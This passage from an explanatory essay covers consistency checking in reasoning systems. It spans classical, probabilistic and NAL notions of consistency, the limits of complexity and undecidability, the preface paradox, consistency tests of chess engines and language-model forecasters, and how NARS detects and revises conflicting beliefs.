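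Wolpert's result depends mostly on the even averaging, which amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. There is little reason to think our world is like that. The argument about certification does not need this assumption. Even in a world where inductive learners were almost always right, a learner could not establish that the next case would go the same way. Wolpert's result, however, applies even to a closed system such as the set of four objects, where a learner could settle the matter by looking at the fourth.

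## What a consistency check can and cannot establish

Like every check, a consistency check relies on something learned or assumed, even though it compares a system's beliefs only with one another and needs no new observations, teacher or answer key. How much a clean result establishes depends partly on the meaning of "consistent", a word that logicians, probability theorists and Wang each use differently.

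### Three kinds of consistency

*Classical consistency* applies to systems that assert statements outright. A set of statements is consistent if it does not entail both a statement and its negation. "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" conflict directly. "All birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly" also conflict, but it takes a step of inference to show it.

*Probabilistic coherence* requires the probabilities a system assigns to obey the axioms of probability. For example, P(A) + P(not A) must equal 1, and "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. A forecaster that gives 60 percent to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain is incoherent. It has not contradicted itself in the classical sense, because it has asserted neither that it will rain nor that it won't. The usual argument for coherence, called the Dutch book argument, is that someone who bets on incoherent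 probabilities can lose money whatever happens.

NAL defines consistency as *agreement of truth-values*. Two beliefs are inconsistent if they have the same content but different truth-values, and a contradiction is the extreme case. By this definition, "bird → flyer" at ⟨1, 0.50⟩ is inconsistent with the same statement at ⟨1, 0.90⟩, although all the evidence behind both is positive. A single belief, such as "bird → flyer" at ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩, is not inconsistent even if it rests on evidence both for and against.

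### From one contradiction to anything

Classical logic gives designers a strong reason to look for contradictions, because a single one allows a system to derive any statement at all:

1. Tweety flies. (A belief.)
2. Tweety flies or the moon is made of cheese. (From 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. Tweety does not fly. (Another belief.)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (From 2 and 3, since one part of the "or" statement must be true and 3 excludes the first.)

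Logicians call this *explosion*. The same steps also prove that the moon is not made of cheese, so deriving a claim no longer gives the system a reason to believe it. A real program never derives everything its beliefs entail, so it may run for years without reaching such a conclusion, but the logic allows it. Paraconsistent logics give up one of the steps to prevent this.

### Consistent and wrong

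In classical logic, a set of statements is consistent if they would all be true in at least one possible world. A consistency check cannot show that ours is such a world. For centuries Europeans had seen only white swans, while black swans lived in Australia. A system with the Europeans' experience could believe that all swans are white without contradicting anything else it believed. A second system that believed some swans are black would pass the same check, although the two beliefs contradict each other.

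A failed check is more informative. Suppose the first system sees a dark bird on a lake and now holds three beliefs: "all swans are white", "this bird is a swan" and "this bird is black". At least one must be false, but the system can restore consistency by giving up any of them, and the conflict gives no reason to prefer one choice. The bird may be a cormorant, or bad light may have made a white swan look black.

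To choose, the system needs some record of where its beliefs came from. In *Dynamic Reasoning Systems* (Schwartz, 2014), the system stores with each belief the time it arrived and the premises behind it. When a contradiction appears, the system traces it back to the responsible premises and stops believing at least one of them. Gogoladze (2016) found in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents* that if all beliefs have equal standing, an agent may repeatedly drop a belief to remove a conflict and then add it again. To avoid this, her agents store pieces of evidence and compute their beliefs from them.

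In NAL, a conflict between beliefs need not mean that anything is wrong, because each belief can accurately summarize different evidence. Suppose one observer has seen nine swans in Europe, all white, and another has seen a single black one in Perth. With k = 1, "swans are white" has the truth value ⟨1, 0.90⟩ for the first observer and ⟨0, 0.50⟩ for the second. A system that has both beliefs can pool the evidence, which gives about ⟨0.90, 0.91⟩.

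### The cost of a full check

A designer might still want to know that a system's beliefs are at least consistent. For statements built from simple propositions with "and", "or" and "not", a truth table can always determine this. It lists every combination of true and false for those propositions, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true.

The number of rows in a truth table doubles with each added proposition. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gives the example of 138 independent propositions, far fewer than the number of beliefs a person holds. The table for these has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked a billion billion rows a second would need about 11 quadrillion years, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe.

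The example exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because nobody has to use a truth table. Modern solvers skip most of the rows and routinely settle practical problems with many thousands of propositions, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast on every problem. Deciding whether a set of propositional statements is consistent is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution (here, a row) is quick to verify, and that a fast general method for finding one would give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture, P ≠ NP, as famous and unproved.

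Comparing beliefs two at a time takes less computation. A system with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly if each comparison is simple. But this would miss the conflict about the swan, because any two of those three beliefs are compatible.

### Undecidability and Gödel's second theorem

First-order logic adds "all" and "some", which create a problem that faster computers cannot solve. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether it is consistent. (Schwartz credits the result to Gödel.) A program that systematically tries every possible proof will eventually find a contradiction if the set is inconsistent. If the set is consistent, the program may search for ever, and its failure to find a contradiction so far never proves that there isn't one.

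These three statements about time are consistent: every event has a later event, no event is later than itself, and if A is later than B and B is later than C, then A is later than C. But if there are any events at all, there must be infinitely many. A program that searched for a contradiction would therefore run forever, and so would one that tried to build a finite example. A cleverer program could handle this case, but Church and Turing's result implies that it would fail on some other case.

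Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) concerns a narrower question, whether a theory can prove its own consistency. It applies to a theory T under three conditions:

- A program could list T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to represent facts about its own proofs, which Gödel achieved by coding proofs as numbers.
- T is consistent.

Under these conditions, T cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses "no number codes a proof in T that 0 = 1".

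Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to consistent theories that can express their own consistency. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak to do this. An inconsistent theory that can express its own consistency will also prove it, because a contradiction implies every sentence. A theory's proof of its own consistency would therefore be poor evidence even if it were available. A different theory may still prove the first one consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in 1936, but he used a principle that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, so anyone who relies on his proof must accept that principle.

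Time and memory usually limit a finite learning system's consistency checks more than undecidability does. Gogoladze notes that limited memory and processing can keep even a rational agent from noticing a contradiction. Undecidability matters for a system that reasons in full first-order logic about an unlimited domain. A robot whose beliefs concern 1,000 particular doors can avoid it by replacing "every door is locked" with 1,000 statements about single doors. The robot could then check its beliefs in principle, though perhaps not in the time it has.

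Gödel's second theorem is the least relevant of the three limits. A robot's beliefs about doors are not a theory of arithmetic, and the robot does not need to prove their consistency from within, so the theorem is not the reason NARS cannot certify what it learns. The theorem and Löb's related theorem become important when a system tries to justify trusting its own proofs. Even a machine free of all three limits could establish that its beliefs were consistent and still believe, falsely, that all swans are white.

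### The preface paradox

The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson published in 1965, casts doubt on whether even consistency, a modest aim, is worthwhile. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and so writes in the preface that some claim in the book is surely false. It seems reasonable to believe each claim and also the preface, yet they cannot all be true.

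Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all are true is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.63. With 300 such claims it is about 0.95. The calculation depends on independence. If every mistake in the 100-claim book came from one bad source, so that the claims stood or fell together, the probability that all were true would be 0.99. If mistakes never occurred together, it could be as low as 0.

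The author's probabilities are coherent, because 0.99 for each claim and 0.37 for all of them together obey the axioms. The contradiction comes from turning the probabilities into all-or-nothing beliefs. If the author believes anything with a probability above 0.95, the author believes each claim but does not believe that all of them are true. In a book of 300 such claims, the author believes that at least one is false. Classical logic does not allow this, because the author is supposed to believe whatever follows from several beliefs together.

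An author could restore classical consistency by deleting the preface, but that would hide a well-founded warning. Deleting a claim at random would also restore it, but if exactly one of the book's 100 claims were mistaken, the author would have a 99% chance of removing a true one. Neither change is likely to make the book more accurate, so here it seems better to tolerate the inconsistency until there is evidence about where the mistake is.

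### Why a sensible reasoner may be inconsistent

In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, Donald Perlis (1986) argues that systems that reason by default face the same problem. He divides default reasoning, such as inferring that Tweety flies because birds fly, into three operations. An *oracle* establishes that nothing known rules out the conclusion, a *jump* turns the tentative conclusion into a plain one, and a *fix* withdraws it if contrary information arrives.

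His argument also depends on what counts as a belief. For Perlis, a reasoner believes whatever it is willing to use as a step in planning. A driver who walks back to where the car was, without looking up the buses in case it has gone, believes that the car is there, even if the driver admits that this is not certain. His premises are then:

1. The reasoner jumps, so it holds its default conclusions as plain beliefs.
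2. The reasoner is *recollective*. It can list its past default conclusions and knows which of them it still holds.
3. The reasoner is *Socratic*. It believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false.
4. The reasoner has the full deductive power of classical logic.

The reasoner can derive from the second and third premises that a particular list of its beliefs contains a falsehood. It believes everything on the list, by the first premise, and can combine those beliefs, by the fourth, into the statement that everything on the list is true, which contradicts its earlier conclusion.

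David Israel argued in 1980 that a reasoner contradicts itself merely by believing that some of its beliefs are false. Perlis replies that no contradiction follows unless the reasoner can also list exactly which beliefs it has. Past default conclusions are easier to list than beliefs in general, as his example shows. A zookeeper has recorded 1,000 birds as healthy and able to fly. The zookeeper believes of each bird that it can fly, and so will not leave any cage open. But when the vet is late, the zookeeper worries, believing that some of the 1,000 are ill and cannot fly.

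Perlis then tried similar assumptions on three established systems of default reasoning. Non-monotonic logic, due to Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, became inconsistent as soon as Perlis added a statement that one of its defaults fails. John McCarthy's circumscription stayed consistent but became useless for default reasoning. Once Perlis added that some bird does not fly, it no longer followed that Tweety does, because Tweety might be the exception. Raymond Reiter's default logic did best, but it also had problems when given both a list of the birds and the fact that one of them could not fly.

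Jane Terry Nutter replies that a default conclusion should stay marked as tentative. "Each bird can tentatively be taken to fly" is compatible with "some bird does not fly". Perlis answers that the mark makes little difference once the reasoner acts. Someone may have grounds to suspect that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and grounds to suspect that he was not, because he was a Republican, but nobody can sensibly use both conclusions in one plan.

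Another reply is to restrict the fourth premise, so that the reasoner may hold many beliefs without combining them all. Perlis accepts that people reason like this, but points out that the beliefs still cannot all be true. He suggests the term *quasi-consistent* for a reasoner whose beliefs entail a contradiction but do not include both a statement and its negation. Such a reasoner can notice the contradiction and attribute it to a mistake somewhere, without accepting everything that follows from it.

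The first premise seems the easiest to give up. A zookeeper who thinks each bird has a 99 percent chance of being able to fly can coherently have good reason both to keep every cage shut, since an escape would be serious, and to miss the vet. NARS likewise stores a default conclusion with a truth-value and never marks it as simply true. Still, a reasoner with limited time cannot hedge against every possibility, and whenever it ignores one, it does something like jumping to a conclusion. Graded beliefs therefore remove the contradiction from the system's stored beliefs, but some of it remains in how the system acts.

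### Testing language models without an answer key

If a system's beliefs are likely to conflict somewhere, looking for the conflicts is a way to find mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this into a method for testing AI systems. A tester asks questions whose correct answers must have a known logical relation, then looks for answers that break it.

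One consistency check tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Even a beginner can see that at least one of those scores must be wrong, without being able to say which.

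They then tested two of OpenAI's language models of the time on 380 sets of forecasting questions. The table gives the share of sets on which each model's violation exceeded 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What correct answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | The same event gets the same probability in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
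| Monotonicity | Running totals, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Improving one kind of consistency did not reliably improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

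*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It then compared the violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. The negation check predicted accuracy much less well, with a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. The sample of forecasters was small, and some of the correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

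Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks they had chosen, but not reliably more accurate. They note that a forecaster could pass three of the ten checks by answering 50 percent to every question.

Newer models are more consistent, at least on some tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked related questions in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. In one case, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is a careful source is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

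0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its other answers. The two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the other models. In every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually the worse of the two for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the implied figure was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5. A user who sees only the gap therefore has no general rule for which figure to trust.

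The result can also depend on how the tester obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model gave to a statement and its negation added up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by more than 0.1 on 66.5 percent of pairs when the probabilities came from the first token of the model's answer, but on only 11.9 percent when the model stated a number.

Consistent errors are the main weakness of this kind of testing. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and varied them in ten ways, such as rewording them or reordering the options. This gave 23,170 observations with known correct answers. The models were wrong less often when they were highly consistent, in about 6 percent of those cases compared with 34 percent of the rest. But most cases were highly consistent,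 so they still contained 60 percent of all the wrong answers. In 77.7 percent of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Asking a second model does not solve the problem, because the two models shared such errors about three and a half times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

A system that finds a conflict still has to resolve it, and how it does so affects accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on groups of related questions, using the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. Consistency violations fell by 82 to 90 percent, and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8 percent. A language model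 without the special training also removed every violation, but made the score 4 percent worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model improved the score by only 2.7 percent, so most of its gain in accuracy came from the reasoning behind the forecasts.

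## How NARS handles contradictions among its own beliefs

NARS finds a conflict between beliefs only when ordinary inference brings them together, so the conflicts it finds depend on how its memory works. It never runs a separate check over all its beliefs. Researchers who test a language model for consistency decide in advance which answers to compare, but NARS has no such tester.

### How conflicting beliefs meet

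NARS divides its memory into concepts. Each concept is named after a term, such as "bird", and gives access to the beliefs and tasks that contain that term. A task is a sentence that the system is working on, such as a new judgment to take in or a question to answer. The system processes a task by combining it with beliefs, one at a time.

NARS never has time to try every combination of tasks and beliefs, so it gives each concept, task and belief a priority and keeps them in containers that Wang calls bags. It draws items from a bag at random, with better odds for those of higher priority. When a bag is full, it discards the item with the lowest priority. Wang and colleagues prefer random selection to a strict queue because low-priority items might otherwise never be selected, and the priorities are based on insufficient knowledge.

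The course notes in Temple University's *Memory and Control* set out a working cycle of six steps, which NARS repeats for as long as it runs:

1. Select a concept from memory.
2. Select a task from that concept.
3. Select a belief from the same concept.
4. Apply whichever inference rules fit the task and the belief, to derive new tasks.
5. Return the selected items with adjusted priorities.
6. Add the new tasks to the concepts they belong to, and report an answer to a user's question if it is the best so far.

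Suppose memory holds 1,000 concepts of equal priority, and the concept "bird" contains 10 tasks and 20 beliefs, also of equal priority. If one of the tasks conflicts with one of the beliefs, the chance that a given cycle selects both is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 1 in 200,000. After 200,000 cycles, there is still a 37 percent chance that NARS has never selected them together. If a user starts asking about birds and the concept's priority rises to 50 times that of each other concept, the chance per cycle rises to about 1 in 4,200. This invented example shows why NARS is likely to find conflicts in matters it is working on and to miss them elsewhere.

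OpenNARS is more likely to find a contradiction when the two beliefs have exactly the same content. It gives a statement such as "bird → flyer" its own concept, with a table of the system's beliefs about it. Wang and colleagues propose considering every belief in the table for each task, which is feasible because the table is small. One Prolog implementation, on the SWI-Prolog website, is set to allow at most 28 beliefs per concept.

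Conflicts among three or more beliefs are harder to find. "Robins are birds", "birds are flyers" and "robins are not flyers" conflict, but no two of them have the same content. NARS can detect the conflict only after it has combined two of them, for example into "robins are flyers", and the lottery that picks which beliefs to combine may not pick those two. A longer chain needs several such steps, and the system may discard one of the links before it completes the chain. *A General Theory of Intelligence* accepts this as a result of limited resources, which force the system to ignore some logically relevant possibilities.

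A conflict the system has found may also get little further attention. OpenNARS multiplies a new judgment's priority by 1 − h, where h is the task's "achieving level". If the system already has a belief with the same content, Wang and colleagues define h as the difference between the two expectations. If the new judgment is at ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and the old belief is at ⟨0, 0.9⟩, their expectations are 0.95 and 0.05, so h is 0.9 and the judgment keeps a tenth of its priority. A judgment that agreed exactly with the old belief would keep all of it. This seems backwards, because they describe h as how much the system already knew of the content. They may have meant to define h as 1 minus the difference.

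In each cycle, ONA takes the highest-priority events from a queue instead of choosing them by lottery. It combines each event with beliefs from high-priority concepts that share a term with it or are linked to it in time. Hammer and Lofthouse also separate a concept's lasting belief, which summarises past events, from its beliefs about the most recent event and the predicted next one. If a door is open at nine and shut at ten, ONA can use the recent belief for a while and need not treat the two reports as a contradiction about the present.

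### Adding up the evidence

When two beliefs with the same content meet and come from separate evidence, NARS merges them with the revision rule. The rule simply adds the amounts of evidence:

w+ = w₁+ + w₂+

w = w₁ + w₂

Because the system stores frequencies and confidences, Wang also gives the rule in those terms in the NAL specification:

f = [f₁c₁(1 − c₂) + f₂c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]

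c = [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

The new frequency is an average of the old ones, weighted by the amount of evidence behind each. The new confidence is always higher than either of the old ones (Temple University, *Basic Inference*).

Suppose one source reports a statement at ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and another reports it at ⟨0, 0.9⟩. With k = 1, each report represents nine units of evidence. Nine of the 18 total units are positive, so the merged belief has f = 9/18 = 0.5 and c = 18/19 ≈ 0.947. The constant k cancels out of the second pair of formulas, so another value would give the same result. According to *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, NARS used k = 2 in 1993. With that value, each report represents 18 units, and the merged confidence is 36/38, also about 0.947.

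Confidence rises when two sources flatly contradict each other, because it measures only the amount of evidence, which has doubled. The merged belief's expectation, however, is 0.5, the same as for a statement about which the system has no evidence.

| | No evidence | Nine units for, nine against |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0 | 0.947 |
| Frequency interval | 0 to 1 | 0.474 to 0.526 |
| Expectation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
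| Expectation after one more positive unit | 0.75 | 0.525 |

Because NARS also stores the confidence, it can tell the two cases apart.

The truth-value does not distinguish a dispute between sources from a genuine mixture of outcomes. A coin that has landed heads nine times in 18 tosses also gives "this coin lands heads" a value of ⟨0.5, 0.947⟩. For the coin, 0.5 is a good forecast of the share of heads in future tosses. If the two reports are about whether a certain bridge has collapsed, one source is wrong, and 0.5 is not a forecast of what later inspections will find.

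Partly for this reason, OpenNARS keeps the original beliefs after it merges them. Wang and colleagues note that beliefs with high confidence tend to be equivocal and so give little guidance, and that a conflict may come from an unstated condition. For example, "the bridge is open" may be true for cyclists and false for lorries. A system that kept only the average would lose the information it needed to discover this. They have also considered an operation called "doubt" that might penalise contradictory premises, but have not settled how it should work.

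*NALA* (2024) uses the revision rule outside NARS for entity alignment, which means finding entries in different databases that refer to the same thing. It merges evidence from several sources with the rule and credits the rule with settling inconsistency. This is accurate in the sense that the rule produces one number, but the number does not show which source is mistaken.

### A general rule against an observation

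The revision rule becomes more controversial when one belief is deduced from a generalisation and the other comes from observation. Suppose NARS believes that birds fly at ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩ and that Tweety is a bird at ⟨1, 0.9⟩. Deduction gives "Tweety flies" a frequency of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.729. An observer then reports that Tweety does not fly, which gives "Tweety flies" a second truth value of ⟨0, 0.9⟩.

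With k = 1, the derived belief is worth 0.729/0.271 ≈ 2.69 units of evidence, of which 2.42 are positive. The observation is worth nine units, all negative. The merged belief therefore has:

f = 2.42/11.69 ≈ 0.21

c = 11.69/12.69 ≈ 0.92

The merged answer has an expectation of about 0.23, compared with 0.05 for the observation alone. If a user asks whether Tweety flies, NARS will give the merged answer because that answer has the higher confidence.

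A critic can object that 2.69 is not a count of actual tests of Tweety. It was sensible to use evidence about other birds before anyone had tested Tweety, but it is less clear why that evidence should still count afterwards.

One reply is that observations can be wrong. The observer may have mistaken another animal for Tweety, or may have watched while Tweety was asleep. If nearly all birds fly, a report of a flightless bird deserves extra suspicion, so the general rule should have some influence. A user who trusts the observer more can enter the report with a higher confidence. At ⟨0, 0.99⟩ it counts as 99 units of evidence, and the merged belief is about ⟨0.02, 0.99⟩.

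The observation also counts against the general rule that birds fly. Tweety is now a bird that does not fly, which by induction gives 0.81 units of negative evidence. Adding these to the rule's existing nine units of evidence changes its truth value from ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩ to about ⟨0.83, 0.91⟩. This seems about right for one exception, but the rule still influences the belief about Tweety.

Another reply depends on how OpenNARS ranks its beliefs. Wang and colleagues define a belief's directness as the number of inputs behind it, raised to a negative power that the designer chooses. With a power of −1, the observation has a directness of 1, the derived belief 1/2 and the merged belief 1/3. Directness would help the original observation keep its place in the table, so that the system could still use it. But directness affects only a belief's priority and is not part of the revision formula.

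These replies justify giving the general rule some weight, but not the particular weight it gets. The 2.69 units come from the confidence of the premises, not from how often observers misjudge birds. Even if the observer never made mistakes, it would take about 46 units of direct negative evidence to bring the merged frequency below 0.05. A user can compensate by choosing each input's confidence carefully, but if every input is left at the same default value, the system has no way to distinguish a careful observation from a rumour.

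### Counting evidence only once

Revision assumes that the two beliefs rest on different evidence. Without that condition, a system could merge a belief with itself and grow more confident without any new evidence. For example, "Bird → flyer" at ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ represents four units of evidence. Merging it with itself would give ⟨0.75, 0.89⟩, and merging the result with itself would give ⟨0.75, 0.94⟩. After ten rounds, the belief would represent 4,096 units with a confidence of 0.9998, and new observations would barely change it.

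To prevent this, NARS gives each belief an evidential base, the set of input sentences from which the system derived it. An input's base contains only that input, and a conclusion's base combines the bases of its premises. The system applies revision only to beliefs whose bases share no input. Wang imposes the same condition on the other two-premise rules to prevent circular inference.

If the bases do overlap, NARS leaves the beliefs separate and uses the choice rule. For a question about a single statement, the choice rule picks the answer with the higher confidence. This can leave out good evidence. Suppose input 1 contains five positive units of evidence, input 2 has four positive units and input 3 has four negative units. NARS has merged inputs 1 and 2 into a belief at ⟨1, 0.90⟩, and inputs 2 and 3 into another at ⟨0.50, 0.89⟩. It cannot merge these two beliefs because both depend on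 input 2, so it answers with ⟨1, 0.90⟩ and ignores the negative evidence. All 13 units together would give about ⟨0.69, 0.93⟩. NARS can still reach that answer by merging the first belief with input 3 itself, if it still has input 3 and happens to select it.

When the candidate answers are about different things, as with "what is a flyer?", the choice rule compares expectations instead. Temple University's *Inference Rules* compares an answer confirmed in n out of n cases with one confirmed in 19 out of 20. With k = 1, the two tie at n = 6, so the first answer wins once it has seven straight successes. With k = 10, it needs 16.

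NARS's protection against double counting has two gaps. The first arises because the record of a belief's base, which Wang calls a stamp, has a maximum length. When NARS combines two stamps, it interleaves them and drops whatever does not fit. Suppose the limit is four inputs, and the system merges a belief based on inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 with one based on inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The combined stamp records only inputs 1 to 4. If the system later merges the result with input 7, it will find no overlap and count that input twice. Wang regards this as undesirable but inevitable for a system with limited resources. A higher limit makes it rarer but uses more memory and slows comparisons. The Prolog implementation sets its limit at 20,000.

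The other gap would remain even if stamps had unlimited length. A stamp identifies sentences, not their sources, and if the same sentence arrives twice, NARS treats each arrival as separate evidence. Suppose ten websites copy one mistaken report, and each copy enters the system at ⟨1, 0.9⟩. NARS counts 90 units of evidence when there are only nine. A correct report at ⟨0, 0.9⟩ from somebody who checked would then lower the frequency only to 0.91, whereas it would be 0.5 if NARS had recognised the ten copies as one report. NARS could learn that the websites copy one another, but the revision rule would not use this knowledge.

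### A conflict among three beliefs

The same notes from Temple University include a short run of NARS in which three beliefs conflict. A user enters "A → B" and "B → C", which together imply "A → C", and then enters "A → C" as false. Each pair of beliefs provides evidence about the third.

| Statement | Input | Worth | Evidence from the other two | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | ⟨1, 0.60⟩ | 1.50 units | 0.24 units against: C is a property of B that A lacks | ⟨0.86, 0.64⟩ |
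| B → C | ⟨1, 0.30⟩ | 0.43 units | 0.48 units against: A is an instance of B but not of C | ⟨0.47, 0.48⟩ |
| A → C | ⟨0, 0.80⟩ | 4.00 units | 0.22 units for: A is a B, and B is a C | ⟨0.05, 0.81⟩ |

NARS corrects all three beliefs and changes the one with the least evidence most, so it does not have to decide which one is wrong. This is an attractive approach because a failed consistency check doesn't show which of the conflicting beliefs to give up. But it depends on sensible confidence values. If the user had entered a false "A → C" with confidence 0.80 and a true "B → C" with confidence 0.30, the true belief would have changed most.

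The timing of the revisions also varied in this run. According to the time stamps, NARS revised "A → C" at step 2, "B → C" at step 13 and "A → B" at step 58. If asked about "A → B" at step 30, it would have given the old answer.

The three beliefs still disagree after revision. Multiplying the new frequencies of "A → B" and "B → C" gives 0.86 × 0.47 ≈ 0.40, while "A → C" has a frequency of 0.05. NARS cannot use this difference to revise them further, because all three beliefs now rest on the same three inputs and the rules do not let it combine them. This ban on double counting prevents circular reasoning, but it also keeps the beliefs from fully agreeing.

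### Why a contradiction about birds does not reach water

In classical logic, a contradiction about birds proves every claim, including unrelated ones, because a reasoner may attach any claim to a belief with "or". The inference rules that operate on NARS's memory don't allow this step. They need two premises that share a term, and they draw a conclusion about the terms in those premises. "Bird → flyer" and "water → liquid" share no term, so NARS cannot combine them, however much its beliefs about flying birds conflict.

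When evidence conflicts, revision gives the system a belief with an intermediate frequency. Even the original reports have confidences below 1, so the system never has two unqualified truths that conflict.

A contradiction can still affect related beliefs. Suppose "bird → flyer" stands at ⟨0.5, 0.947⟩ after a dispute, and the system also believes "flyer → light thing" at ⟨1, 0.9⟩. Deduction then gives "bird → light thing" at ⟨0.5, 0.43⟩. Two more deductions, each using another belief at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, lower the confidence to 0.19 and then 0.09. If all the evidence for "bird → flyer" had been positive, the three confidences would have been 0.85, 0.77 and 0.69. Disputed beliefs lose their influence faster than undisputed ones because deduction multiplies the premises' frequencies into the conclusion's confidence.

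A long enough chain of shared terms could connect birds to water, because birds drink it. The requirement of a shared term therefore limits the system to relevant inferences without dividing its knowledge into isolated parts. A conflict about a widely connected term such as "animal" could affect much of memory, though its effect on distant beliefs would be weak.

OpenNARS makes one exception to this requirement. Before new events reach the main memory, they pass through short-term buffers, where the system can link events merely because they happened close together. If a bird takes off and it then starts to rain, the system may form the hypothesis that rain follows the flight of birds. The system marks such hypotheses so that a failed prediction counts against them. Such a hypothesis could connect a disputed belief about birds to the weather, but only based on events the system had observed.

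### Published criticisms

Funakoshi (2022), in *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic*, objects that NAL relies on superficial matches between symbols. This can hide contradictions, because NARS can merge two beliefs only if it recognises that their content is the same. "Doctors are well paid" and "physicians are badly paid" belong to different concepts, so NARS will not connect them unless it has learned that doctors and physicians are similar. Funakoshi proposes adding embeddings, which represent each term as a position in a numerical space, with related terms close together. Embeddings would probably help NARS find such conflicts, but they might also produce false conflicts between beliefs about terms that are close but not equivalent, such as "doctor" and "nurse".

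Funakoshi also calls NARS's reasoning algorithm "very naive" and argues that it struggles to avoid useless inferences and reach significant ones in time. Funakoshi suggests that reinforcement learning might train the system to select better premises. Wang and his collaborators accept that the control mechanism is unfinished. Selecting premises better would directly improve the system's detection of conflicts, but Funakoshi's alternative was still a theory in 2022 and had not been tested quantitatively.

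*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (Goertzel, 2024) suggests that NARS may depend on hidden independence assumptions, since some of its results resemble those of a formula that makes such an assumption. That formula comes from Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a rival system that Goertzel developed. The comparison is shaky because the deduction formula the paper attributes to NARS differs from the one in Wang's specification. Still, the suspicion has some basis, because the specification treats the values in its formulas as independent and justifies this by requiring distinct evidential bases. Inputs with distinct bases may still not be independent, as in the example of the ten websites.

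Goertzel also observes that the NAL formula for induction departs sharply from statistical practice, because it copies the conclusion's frequency from one premise without adjusting for how common the things in question are.

The most recent criticism from inside the project is Xu's July 2026 finding that NAL's way of negating goals leads to a paradox. Xu tried a repair on four very small cases, none of which involves sources that disagree about a fact.

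### Tests in ONA

Recent studies of ONA report good results on several kinds of task, but none of the studies described here tests how ONA handles two sources that contradict each other. The 2026 benchmark in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* may seem to test this, because one of its three possible answers is "False".

The benchmark has 1,000 problems, each with premises in English and a claim to assess. ONA needs one or two steps of reasoning for the 400 easy problems, three to five for the 300 medium ones and six to nine for the 300 hard ones. A program translates a first-order version of each problem into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. ONA then runs for 20 inference cycles before it receives the question. A frequency of at least 0.50 counts as "True", one of at most 0.05 as "False", and anything in between, or no answer, as "Uncertain".

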